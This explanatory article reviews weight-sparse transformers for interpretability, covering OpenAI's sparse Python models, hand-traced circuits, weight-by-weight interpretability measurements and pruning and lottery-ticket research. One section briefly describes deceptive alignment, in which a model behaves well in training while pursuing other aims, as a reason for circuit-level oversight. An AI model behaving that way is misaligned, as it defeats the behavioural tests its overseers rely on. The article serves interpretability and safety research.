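# Does training AI models to be sparse for interpretability cost capability or safety?

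## What is a sparse model, and why might it be easier to understand?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers, often billions of them. Its weights are the numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does its task well. In an ordinary network, or dense model, nearly every weight ends up nonzero, while in a weight-sparse model most weights are exactly zero. A zero weight has the same effect as a missing connection in the network.

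Engineers became interested in sparsity because a program can in principle skip every multiplication by zero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many ways of trying to do this. A newer reason for interest is that a person may be able to follow how a network reaches its answer if each part connects to only a few others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on this principle and traced some of their simplest behaviours connection by connection (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

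### Inside a language model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and revise that list layer by layer. Researchers call the list the residual stream and each position in it a channel; most of the OpenAI models have 2,048 channels. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers that does no computation itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back for later layers to use. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

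The layers alternate between two kinds. One kind, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number in the stream by a separate weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, whose output is the neuron's activation. A common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

MLP neurons work on one token at a time, so the model uses attention to carry information between tokens. For example, to close a Python string that opened with a double quotation mark forty tokens ago, the model needs information from that earlier token to choose the right mark. An attention layer computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each earlier one. Where the two match strongly, it copies a third quantity, the "value", from the earlier token to the current one.

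Training scores a model on how well it predicts real text. At each token, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 scores 0, one half scores 0.69, and one tenth scores 2.3, so lower is better. The pretraining loss is the average of these scores over the broad body of text on which a model first trains. Researchers often use it to measure capability, but it is a crude measure because it averages over everything the model predicts, including commas.

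### Circuits, and why anyone wants them

Anyone who has a model's weights can follow every multiplication without understanding why those multiplications produce the right answer. Elhage and colleagues compare the problem to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The field of mechanistic interpretability works on this problem, usually by explaining models in terms of circuits.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the term "circuit" its present meaning while studying InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. A circuit is a set of features, meaning properties of the input that the network detects, together with the weighted connections between them. They traced how the network builds a dog-head detector from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Gao and colleagues define circuits at a finer grain, with single neurons or channels as nodes and single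 nonzero weights as edges. Some earlier circuit diagrams for language models used whole attention heads as nodes, each containing thousands of weights, so much of the computation inside the heads remained unexplained.

Much of the interest in circuits comes from AI safety. Developers mostly judge a model by how it behaves in tests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on behaviour, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. A circuit would let an inspector check how the model arrived at its good behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists better oversight and early warning of unsafe behaviour among the goals, but acknowledges that mechanistic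 interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether today's methods can catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. Reading circuits off the weights would be laborious but possible if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, and these "polysemantic" neurons multiply the work. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine those one by one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that it seems rare for a neuron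 in a large language model to have a clean meaning.

Their proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this overlap need not ruin the computation, because only a few concepts are present in any one input, so most of the possible interference between them does not occur.

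If two concepts, such as French text and chess notation, each occur independently in 5% of inputs, they occur together in 0.25% of inputs (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). They can share one neuron if its output can be negative, with positive values representing French and negative values representing chess. One later neuron can detect the positive values and another the negative ones. Both give the right answer unless French and chess occur together and cancel, which happens in one input out of 400. Without sharing, the network would have to drop one of the concepts and would then miss it in one input out of 20, so sharing works much better. This advantage disappears when the concepts are common. If each occurred in half of all inputs, they would collide in a quarter of them.

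Elhage and colleagues found that small networks behave in much this way when trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and lost the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, stored as pairs of opposites like French and chess above. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so larger spaces have room for far more features. A network can therefore represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns.

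Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one disputed hypothesis about where they come from. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy results, and *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cautions that a calculation about a single bottleneck does not describe an entire deep network.

The case for sparse training also relies on a conjecture in *Toy Models* that the networks people train in practice are noisy simulations of much larger, highly sparse networks. If that is right, dense models are tangled because they compress these larger networks, and one could try to train the larger, untangled network directly.

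### What the zeros do

Suppose a model has 2,048 channels in its residual stream and the usual four MLP neurons per channel, so each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons. The matrix of weights feeding those neurons has 2,048 × 8,192 entries, or about 16.8 million. In a dense model, each neuron takes input from all 2,048 channels. If only 1% of the weights are kept, about 168,000 remain, so on average each neuron has about 20 inputs and each channel feeds about 82 neurons.

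The reduction in connections multiplies from layer to layer. To trace a neuron back to the neurons of an earlier MLP layer, researchers follow its inputs to the channels of the stream, then find which earlier neurons wrote to those channels. In the dense model, a single neuron has 16.8 million such routes. If only 1% of the weights are nonzero in each matrix on either side of the stream, it has just under 1,700. That is still a lot to read through, so researchers then cut the model down to the part that one task needs.

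Having fewer connections would make a model easier to understand even if its individual neurons remained hard to interpret, but the hope is that sparsity also makes the neurons clearer. Suppose a concept is spread over 200 channels. A neuron needs 200 weights to read all of them, which is impossible if it is limited to 20. Training under such a limit favours solutions that put the concept on one channel, where a neuron can detect it with one weight. Gao and colleagues reason that when neurons can read from and write to only a few channels, the model benefits less from spreading a concept over many channels or using more neurons for it than necessary.

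The same number of nonzero weights, written L0, can also be spread over a larger matrix. An L0 of 168,000 fills 1% of the matrix above, or 0.25% of one twice as large in each direction. The larger matrix has twice as many neurons, so there is less need for each to represent several concepts. Sparsity and extra neurons don't guarantee one meaning per neuron, since a neuron with twenty inputs can still respond to two unrelated things. Gao and colleagues report that in their harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

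### Other things called sparse

Machine-learning papers also use "sparse" for several other arrangements, which affect interpretability differently. Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on any one input, although their weights may be dense. If 5% of the 8,192 neurons are active, about 410 need examining, but each still sums 2,048 products, and the next input may activate a different 410. ReLU produces some activation sparsity as a by-product. Other designs enforce it by keeping only the largest activations in a layer, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does in its MLP layers. Weight and activation sparsity can be combined, as in the OpenAI models, which also keep three in four activations at zero.

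Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, which split a layer into separate blocks called experts and send each token to a few of them. Most of the model is unused for any given token, which saves computation. However, nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class these models as weight-dense. Routing tokens to experts is also not the same as activation sparsity. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) measured activations within each expert and found them about as sparse as those of dense language models.

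Sparse attention limits which earlier tokens each token can draw on. This leaves fewer places a piece of information could have come from, but it doesn't make the weight matrices any sparser.

The zeros in a weight-sparse model can be introduced before, during or after training. The timing matters for interpretability because only a constraint that acts during training can steer the model towards a computation that suits few connections. According to Tasou and colleagues, the most common method is pruning after training, in which engineers train a dense model fully, rank its weights, often simply by size, and delete the least important. This leaves the dense model's learned computation with pieces missing, and a model that wasn't trained to be sparse may perform poorly after extreme pruning. The OpenAI team instead imposed the zeros during training, so that the model learned its computation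 within that limit. Fixing the pattern of zeros before training starts is simpler, but generally reduces accuracy.

Researchers prune models to find circuits as well as to make them smaller. To find a circuit, they delete the parts of a dense or sparse model that a single task does not need, then study what is left.

### What "cost" can mean

The most obvious drawback of weight sparsity is that a sparse model predicts worse than a dense one of the same size. Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights fixed, zeros included, and found that the loss rose as they set more of the weights to zero. But the comparison depends on which weights count toward size. A sparse model that looks weak for its total number of weights may look strong for its number of nonzero weights.

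A developer can recover the lost quality by using a larger sparse model, but that takes more computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run, so a developer with a fixed budget ends up with a less capable model. A matrix with 1% of its weights should need only 1% of the multiplications, but graphics chips do these multiplications inefficiently because the zeros follow no regular pattern, which is known as unstructured sparsity. The chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers. When Tasou and colleagues ran leading programs for such matrices on a graphics chip, most reached no more than 3% of the chip's peak speed.

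Sparsity could harm safety even if the model's loss stays low. A sparse model might be easier to manipulate than a dense one, or worse at refusing dangerous requests. Explanations of how it works can also do harm. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. A sparse model could be affordable and predict as well as a dense one, yet still leave people less safe if they trusted it because of an incorrect circuit diagram.

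## How are weight-sparse transformers trained, and what has been found inside them?

Gao and colleagues based their sparse models on the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most of the sparse models have eight layers and handle at most 256 tokens at a time. The team trained them only on Python code that two larger OpenAI models had written. Of this code, 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and 25 billion were closer to the full range of Python. The team hoped the simple code would bring out clear circuits in small models, but did not test whether it did. They presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

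### Training with most weights at zero

Training starts from a dense model. At each step, the program computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight slightly to lower the loss. A standard method called AdamW uses the gradient to adjust all the weights. The program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, including the matrix that turns each token into its first list of numbers.

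A weight that the program sets to zero can become nonzero again. The next training step adjusts it along with every other weight, and the program keeps it if it is then larger than the smallest of the other remaining weights. The pattern of connections can therefore keep changing during training, which is impossible if engineers fix the zeros in advance.

The team steadily reduces the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, until as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. As the number of nonzero weights (L0) falls, the team increases the step size in proportion to 1/√L0, so it doubles when L0 falls to a quarter of its earlier value. Without this correction, reducing the weights gradually brought no benefit.

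Much of the training recipe came from trial and error. To avoid neurons that never do anything, the program leaves every neuron at least four nonzero weights. This raised the loss, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would do it again. They also found a bug that made some parts of the model, such as the token matrix, turn sparse abruptly midway through training. Fixing it made the results very slightly worse, so they left the bug in.

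One part of the model is deliberately dense, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers that captures how likely each token in the model's small vocabulary is to follow each other token. The model adds the current token's row to its final scores before turning them into probabilities. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but they all have the same simple meaning, and with them the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

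The model keeps its activations sparse in a similar way, retaining only the quarter of them farthest from zero at several points in each layer. Gao and colleagues found that moderate activation sparsity helped, but that making activations much sparser worsened the combination of loss and circuit size.

### Measuring interpretability by pruning

To compare models quantitatively, the team wrote 20 small Python tasks in which the next token is one of two options. In one task, a variable is set to either a set or a string, and the model must later choose between `.add` and `+=`. In another, the model must decide from a file's name whether to open the file for reading or writing.

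For each task, an automatic search then finds a small set of nodes that can still perform it. Every node gets an adjustable number between −1 and 1, called its mask. If the mask is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the program deletes the node for all tokens and prompts. The search adjusts the masks to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node that remains. An on-off switch provides no useful gradient, because moving a mask from 0.3 to 0.4 changes nothing. The program therefore uses the on-off switch when it runs the model, but computes gradients as if the switch were a smooth curve.

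After the search, Gao and colleagues keep just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). An even split between the two options would give a loss of 0.69. The team also scales and shifts the pruned model's final scores to fit the task better, but says it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

The program deletes a node by freezing its activation at its average over the training text, a method called mean ablation. This removes only what varies from one input to another. If a neuron's output always stays close to 5, setting it to zero instead would disturb everything downstream, even though the neuron carries no information about the task.

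Researchers often use a different test, activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a matching prompt that has the opposite answer. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores this way, but the circuits were incomplete. In the set-or-string task, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching leaves the name intact, so the search would miss the part of the circuit that copies it. Mean ablation deletes the name, so the pruned model fails unless the search keeps that part.

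The team measures interpretability by counting the edges left between the surviving nodes and taking the geometric mean over the 20 tasks. This keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have an ordinary mean of 505 but a geometric mean of 100 (the square root of 10 × 1,000).

### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that had about the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any target task loss. In both models, they could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by including more edges.

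Part of the difference comes from the way edges are counted. The search removes whole nodes, and the nodes that remain in a dense model keep all their connections to one another. If 30 channels feed 30 neurons, a dense model has 900 edges between them, while a model with only 1% of its weights nonzero, placed at random, has about 9. A sparse model could lose this advantage by needing many more nodes for the same task, but on these tasks it did not. The comparison also matches the models only on loss, although the sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

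The circuits are still large by human standards. The automatic search typically finds circuits with hundreds or thousands of edges, so the nine-edge example below is exceptionally small.

The pruned circuit can perform its task with every other node frozen at its average value. When the team instead deleted only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the model's nodes, performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the model could not do the task alone. Neither test shows whether the circuit works the same way inside the full model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuit works differently there.

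### The circuit that closes a string

A small circuit may still be impossible to understand, so Gao and colleagues analyzed three by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each, removing leftover nodes and testing their descriptions of each circuit by changing individual activations.

The simplest of the three closes strings. After code such as `print("hello`, the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. It does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges, which lie in the first MLP layer and one much later attention layer.

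The opening token is either `("` or `('`. Channel 207 of the residual stream carries the signal for a double quote, and channel 205 for a single quote. In the first MLP layer, neuron 863 takes its input from channel 207 and detects double quotes, while neuron 2790 takes its input from channel 205 and detects single quotes, which accounts for two edges.

Both neurons then write to the same two channels, which adds four edges. Channel 985 becomes positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where a string opened. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the quote type.

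The attention layer then carries this information to the end of the string. It computes its key from channel 985 and its value from channel 460, with one edge for each. The query is a constant positive number, so it needs no edge. The model multiplies the query by each token's key to get a score for that token, and gives each token a share of attention proportional to *e* raised to its score. Suppose the opening quote scores 6 and each of 40 other tokens scores 0. Since e⁶ is about 403, the quote receives 403/443 of the attention, or 91%. The attention layer therefore copies forward little except the quote's value, which is positive or negative depending on the type of quote.

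The ninth edge writes the result to channel 83. A positive number there leads the model to predict `")`, and a negative one `')`. Gao and colleagues get 12 nodes by counting channels 985 and 460 twice each, once where the neurons write to them and once where the attention layer reads them. The other eight nodes are the two input channels, the two neurons, the query, the key, the value and channel 83.

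Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model closes strings in their task, but the account simplifies slightly by treating the query as constant. When they replaced the query with a true constant over all the training text, the average loss rose by 0.000026. Removing the query altogether raised it by 0.000147, so treating it as constant loses roughly a sixth of what it contributes.

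They also checked whether the nodes keep their meaning outside the task. Channel 83 does so well across ordinary Python code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But the team picked it as a good example, and says that only some of the nodes have a single meaning in this way.

The circuit's main parts (the two neurons, the query-key pair and the value) have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Someone who knew nothing about the quotation-mark task would have to make sense of all 41 to find the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that this is possible. By comparison, a single MLP neuron in a dense model with 2,048 channels would have 4,096 edges, half inputs and half outputs.

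### Counting brackets and tracking variables

In the next task, the model must close an unfinished Python list with `]` if the list is flat, or with `]]` if it is inside another list. To choose correctly, it has to determine how deeply the brackets are nested.

Each `[` token puts a signal on three channels, which an attention head in layer 2 adds together into a single bracket detector. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends almost equally to all tokens and averages the detector over the text so far. If the detector is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, one open bracket among 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05, and two give 0.10. The head writes this average to channel 1249 as a measure of depth. The measure also depends on the length of the text, a weakness the team used to make the model fail.

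A second attention head, in layer 4, converts the depth into a yes-or-no signal. It has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for attention but adds nothing to the output. The head uses the depth as its query, so doubling the depth doubles the tokens' scores. Suppose the sink scores 20, and each of 20 tokens scores 12 in a flat list and 24 in a nested one. The tokens get less than 1% of the attention in the flat list and more than 99% in the nested list. The head therefore produces a strong output only for the nested list, which makes the model predict `]]`.

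This description needed more manual editing than the one for strings. Gao and colleagues left out layer 3, an attention layer that also writes to the depth channel, and they believe it only amplifies what layer 2 has written. To check, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's. The loss over all the training text rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. Layer 3 is therefore mostly but not entirely redundant at that channel.

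The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They say that tracing this circuit would probably be difficult without data from the task.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. In `current = set()`, the name comes at an earlier token than the type, so an attention head in layer 4 copies the name onto the `set()` token. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 matches the two names and copies the type to the new position, where the model uses it to choose between `.add` and `+=`. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues present this account more cautiously, as what they believe after inspecting the circuit.

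Even for simple two-choice tasks, the number of edges a reader would have to examine rises from 41 to 100 to as many as 1,500. The team also selected these circuits because they seemed simple, so they are among the easier ones.

### Explaining single weights

Researchers began all of this work by choosing a task. The work can explain how a model closes strings, but a weight that helps close strings may do something else in other text, and most weights are not part of any circuit traced so far. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

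Outsiders can now inspect those parts. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* is a downloadable copy of the model with the bracket and variable circuits. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an online viewer with automatically written labels for the MLP neurons and channels of OpenAI's Python model. Positive and negative activations needed separate labels because both can carry meaning. One neuron, for example, is strongly positive on the keyword `for` and strongly negative on the function `sorted`. This resembles the neuron that French and chess shared in the earlier example, so extreme sparsity has not removed every double meaning. Lin, Chanin and Hanna warn that nobody has fully validated the work.

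In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to find, for each weight, a short rule that predicts where in ordinary text that weight matters. They applied the method to four models. One was OpenAI's sparse Python model. Two, one sparse and one dense, came from Drori; they share an architecture and were trained on simple English stories. The fourth was Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model trained on a broad mixture of text.

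Their program sets one weight to zero and compares the model's predictions with the original ones at every token. It collects the places where the predictions change most, which together account for up to 90% of the total effect, and passes them to a large language model along with the eight tokens on each side. The language model writes up to 100 candidate rules, such as "this token is `import` or `from`". Each rule is a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text.

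A good rule should cover all the places where the weight matters and no others. To score a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere and then restores it only where the rule is true. The share of the lost performance that comes back is the rule's recovery. The program then restores the weight only where the rule is false instead, and the share that comes back is the inverse. The score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse.

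Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, undoing nine-tenths of the increase, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule is false lowers the loss to 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the lower of the recovery (0.9) and one minus the inverse (0.8), so it is 0.8.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes rules that would pass just by being true almost everywhere. A rule that was true at a random half of positions would score about 0.5 and fail.

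With 100 attempts per weight, some rules will fit the sample text by luck. The researchers therefore split their text into 12 slices, used the first to write and select the rules, and kept the rest for testing. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its average score over ten of the test slices passes the threshold and is reliably above what noise could produce.

| Model | Score on the original text | Score on one new slice | Robust rate over ten new slices |
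|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter tests lower every rate, but they lower the dense models' rates far more. An earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gave only the higher figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity, and the robust rate is about six times higher in the sparse one. The Python model's rate may be higher partly because code is more regular than English.

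In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the robust test. The dense models have hardly any weights with an effect that large, which fits the idea that they spread their computation over many weights. It also means that a method that removes one weight at a time has few large effects to study in dense models.

The study also independently checks part of the string circuit. Two of the circuit's edges, the weight from channel 207 to the double-quote neuron and the weight from channel 205 to the single-quote neuron, have rules that score 0.98 or higher. Another weight into the double-quote neuron scores 0.00. Elsewhere in the same model, a neuron that seems simply to detect numbers has separate input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

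### What the weight-by-weight study leaves out

About 85% of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled from the Python model fail the robust test, as do about 90% of those from the sparse story model. They argue that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation if you count the zeros, which need none. The rate for nonzero weights is more informative, because counting zeros would make a model with 99% of its weights at zero 99% explained before anyone examined it.

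Some of the failures may be due more to the method than to the weights. The rules can test nearby tokens, but they cannot easily express that a phrase refers to a person, or keep track of something across a long passage. For example, one weight reduces the model's tendency to predict a closing quote while a string is still open. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the eight tokens before it. The choice of language model also changed the share of interpretable weights by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models had the higher share with all four that the researchers tried.

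A successful rule describes when a weight matters but does not explain what the weight does. Knowing that a weight matters at the word `import`, for example, does not reveal what the neuron computes from it or how later layers use the result. A true-or-false rule can also miss information carried by the size of an activation. In the bracket task, one node takes three distinct values, depending on whether the position is outside any list, inside one list or inside two.

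The rates also cover only weights in MLP layers. Attention carried the information between tokens in all three circuits that Gao and colleagues traced by hand, but nobody has yet measured what share of attention weights would pass the same test.

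## What do pruning and lottery tickets show about the price of sparsity?

Engineers have been deleting weights from neural networks since around 1990, mostly to save memory and computation, and measuring how much accuracy the networks lose. Most of these experiments involve much milder sparsity than the OpenAI models, which kept as few as one weight in 1,000, but they cover many more networks. They also help explain why a network may need most of its weights during training even if it can do without them afterwards.

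In many image-recognition networks, pruning can remove more than 90% of the weights without lowering accuracy. But when researchers trained networks with only the surviving connections from the start, they usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin (2018) argued in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that such small networks can learn well if they start with the right weights. A large network starts with random weights, and by luck some small set of its connections gets weights that suit learning. According to the hypothesis, this set, the "winning ticket", can be trained alone to match the full network's accuracy in no more steps.

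To find tickets, they trained a full network, deleted the smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to their initial random values. Then they trained what was left and repeated the cycle, often deleting 20% of the remaining weights each time. Fifteen rounds at that rate leave about 3.5% of the weights (0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035).

One of Frankle and Carbin's networks, Lenet, has 266,000 weights and recognizes handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest loss on held-back examples 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6%, it was about as fast and accurate as the full network, and with fewer it got worse. VGG-19, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, has 20 million weights and needed only 1.5% of them, provided that training began with small steps. The starting values also mattered. When Frankle and Carbin kept the pruned Lenet's connections but drew new random starting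 values, accuracy began to fall at 21% of the weights instead of 2.9%.

Winning tickets don't let developers train sparse networks with little compute, because this method identifies the right connections only after the dense network has finished training. Frankle and Carbin had to train each network 15 or more times in a row. If each round removed 20% of the remaining weights, it would take 21 rounds to get down to 1% of the weights and 31 to reach one in 1,000. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, list efficiency and scalability among the open problems, and Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, say the process takes too much compute to be practical for today's large language models.

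Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, without testing it, that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets. If they are right, the deleted weights were useful during training even though the finished network works without them.

### Larger networks need a head start

The original experiments used small networks and easy image tasks. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) repeated them with a transformer that translates English into German and with ResNet-50, a network of about 25 million weights that classifies photographs from the large ImageNet dataset. They could not reproduce the effect in either.

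*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) confirmed the failure and found a way to avoid it. When the researchers reset a pruned ResNet-50 to its original random values and retrained it, it reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. A network with randomly chosen connections did almost as well, at 73.1%. But when they rewound the remaining weights to their values from about 5% of the way through training, the pruned network matched the full one.

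To see why, they trained two copies of a network on the same images in different random orders, then blended the two sets of weights in various proportions. If the blends worked as well as the two copies, the order of the images had made little difference, so the network was already heading for a particular kind of solution when they copied it. At high sparsity, pruned networks did as well as the full ones only if their blends worked. LeNet's blends worked even when they copied it before any training, but larger networks needed some training first.

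A large network may therefore need all its connections only briefly before a sparse one can replace it. But the researchers still had to train the full network to learn which connections to keep. Rewinding also has limits. For ResNet-20, a small network, no rewinding point they tried was enough once fewer than 13.4% of the weights remained. For VGG-16 the limit was 1.2%, so how far one network can be pruned is a poor guide to how far another can be.

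### Supermasks

Choosing which weights to keep can also take the place of training. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that deleting certain weights from an untrained network can make it perform a task. They called these patterns of deletions supermasks. With the remaining weights left at their random values, the networks reached 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%.

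Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) took this much further in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*. Their method gives every weight a score, trains only the scores, and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer without changing their values. They kept 30% of the weights in an untrained network of 69 million and reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has about as many weights as they kept. The full network reaches 78.1% when its weights are trained normally.

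This works because there are so many possible masks. There are 252 ways to keep five weights out of ten, but only ten ways to keep one. With millions of weights, there are so many combinations that some happen to compute something useful. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights and poor results when they kept very few, so supermasks don't provide extreme sparsity without hurting performance.

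These results do, however, give a reason for caution about circuits, because searching for the right mask can create an ability that the original network did not have. The OpenAI team's circuit search also learns a mask, but it keeps or deletes whole nodes, so it has far fewer combinations to choose from.

### Why sparse networks get stuck

Gale and colleagues gradually deleted the smallest weights of ResNet-50 while it trained. With 80% of its weights at zero, the network reached 76.52% accuracy, compared with 76.69% for the dense version. When they trained the final pattern of connections from scratch, the results were worse at every sparsity they tried, and the gap grew as the networks became sparser. Doubling the training steps helped but did not close the gap.

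Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, investigated where sparse training goes wrong. They moved in a straight line from the sparse network's starting weights to the good solution that pruning had found, and the loss fell all the way. Ordinary training still ended at a different solution, separated from the good one by a barrier of higher loss. They found no curved path around the barrier that used only the sparse network's own connections. When they let the path use the deleted weights as well, they found one along which the loss fell almost all the way.

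A network that is sparse from the start of training can get stuck at a poor solution that a dense network could escape by adjusting the weights the sparse one lacks. Evci and colleagues conjecture that gradual pruning works better because it removes those extra weights slowly. The OpenAI training method also leaves a way to escape, since deleted weights can return, but it requires the computation of a dense model throughout training.

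### Moving connections during training

Keeping the network sparse but letting its connections change during training takes less compute. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called RigL that does this. RigL starts with a random pattern of connections. Every 100 steps, it deletes the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections where the gradient is largest, which is where a new weight would reduce the loss fastest. The new weights start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's output. RigL replaces up to 30% of the connections at a time at first, then gradually fewer, and stops replacing them about three quarters of the way through training.

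The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 with different training methods. The dense network scores 76.8%.

| Method | 80% of weights at zero | 90% of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Smaller dense network with a similar number of weights | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Connections move, new ones chosen at random | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% |
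| Gradual pruning of a dense network | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| RigL with five times as many steps | 76.6% | 75.7% |

Sparse networks with fixed random connections do worse than smaller dense networks, so sparsity only helps if the connections are in the right places. RigL closes about three quarters of the gap between fixed connections and gradual pruning. At 90% sparsity, with five times as many training steps, it comes within about a percentage point of the dense network's accuracy. This would take half the dense network's training computation on a chip that could skip the zeros. At 96.5% sparsity, a long run with a better distribution of connections across layers reached 72.75% accuracy.

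Results were less encouraging on the one language task, in which a small model predicts text character by character. RigL beat the other ways of training sparse networks but did not match pruning.

### Pruning language models in one step

Retraining a very large language model after each round of pruning takes too much compute, so researchers looked for ways to remove weights from a finished model in one step. The method in *SparseGPT* (2023) took less than 4.5 hours on OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, then the largest openly available models. It removed up to 60% of their weights, more than 100 billion, with a negligible increase in perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

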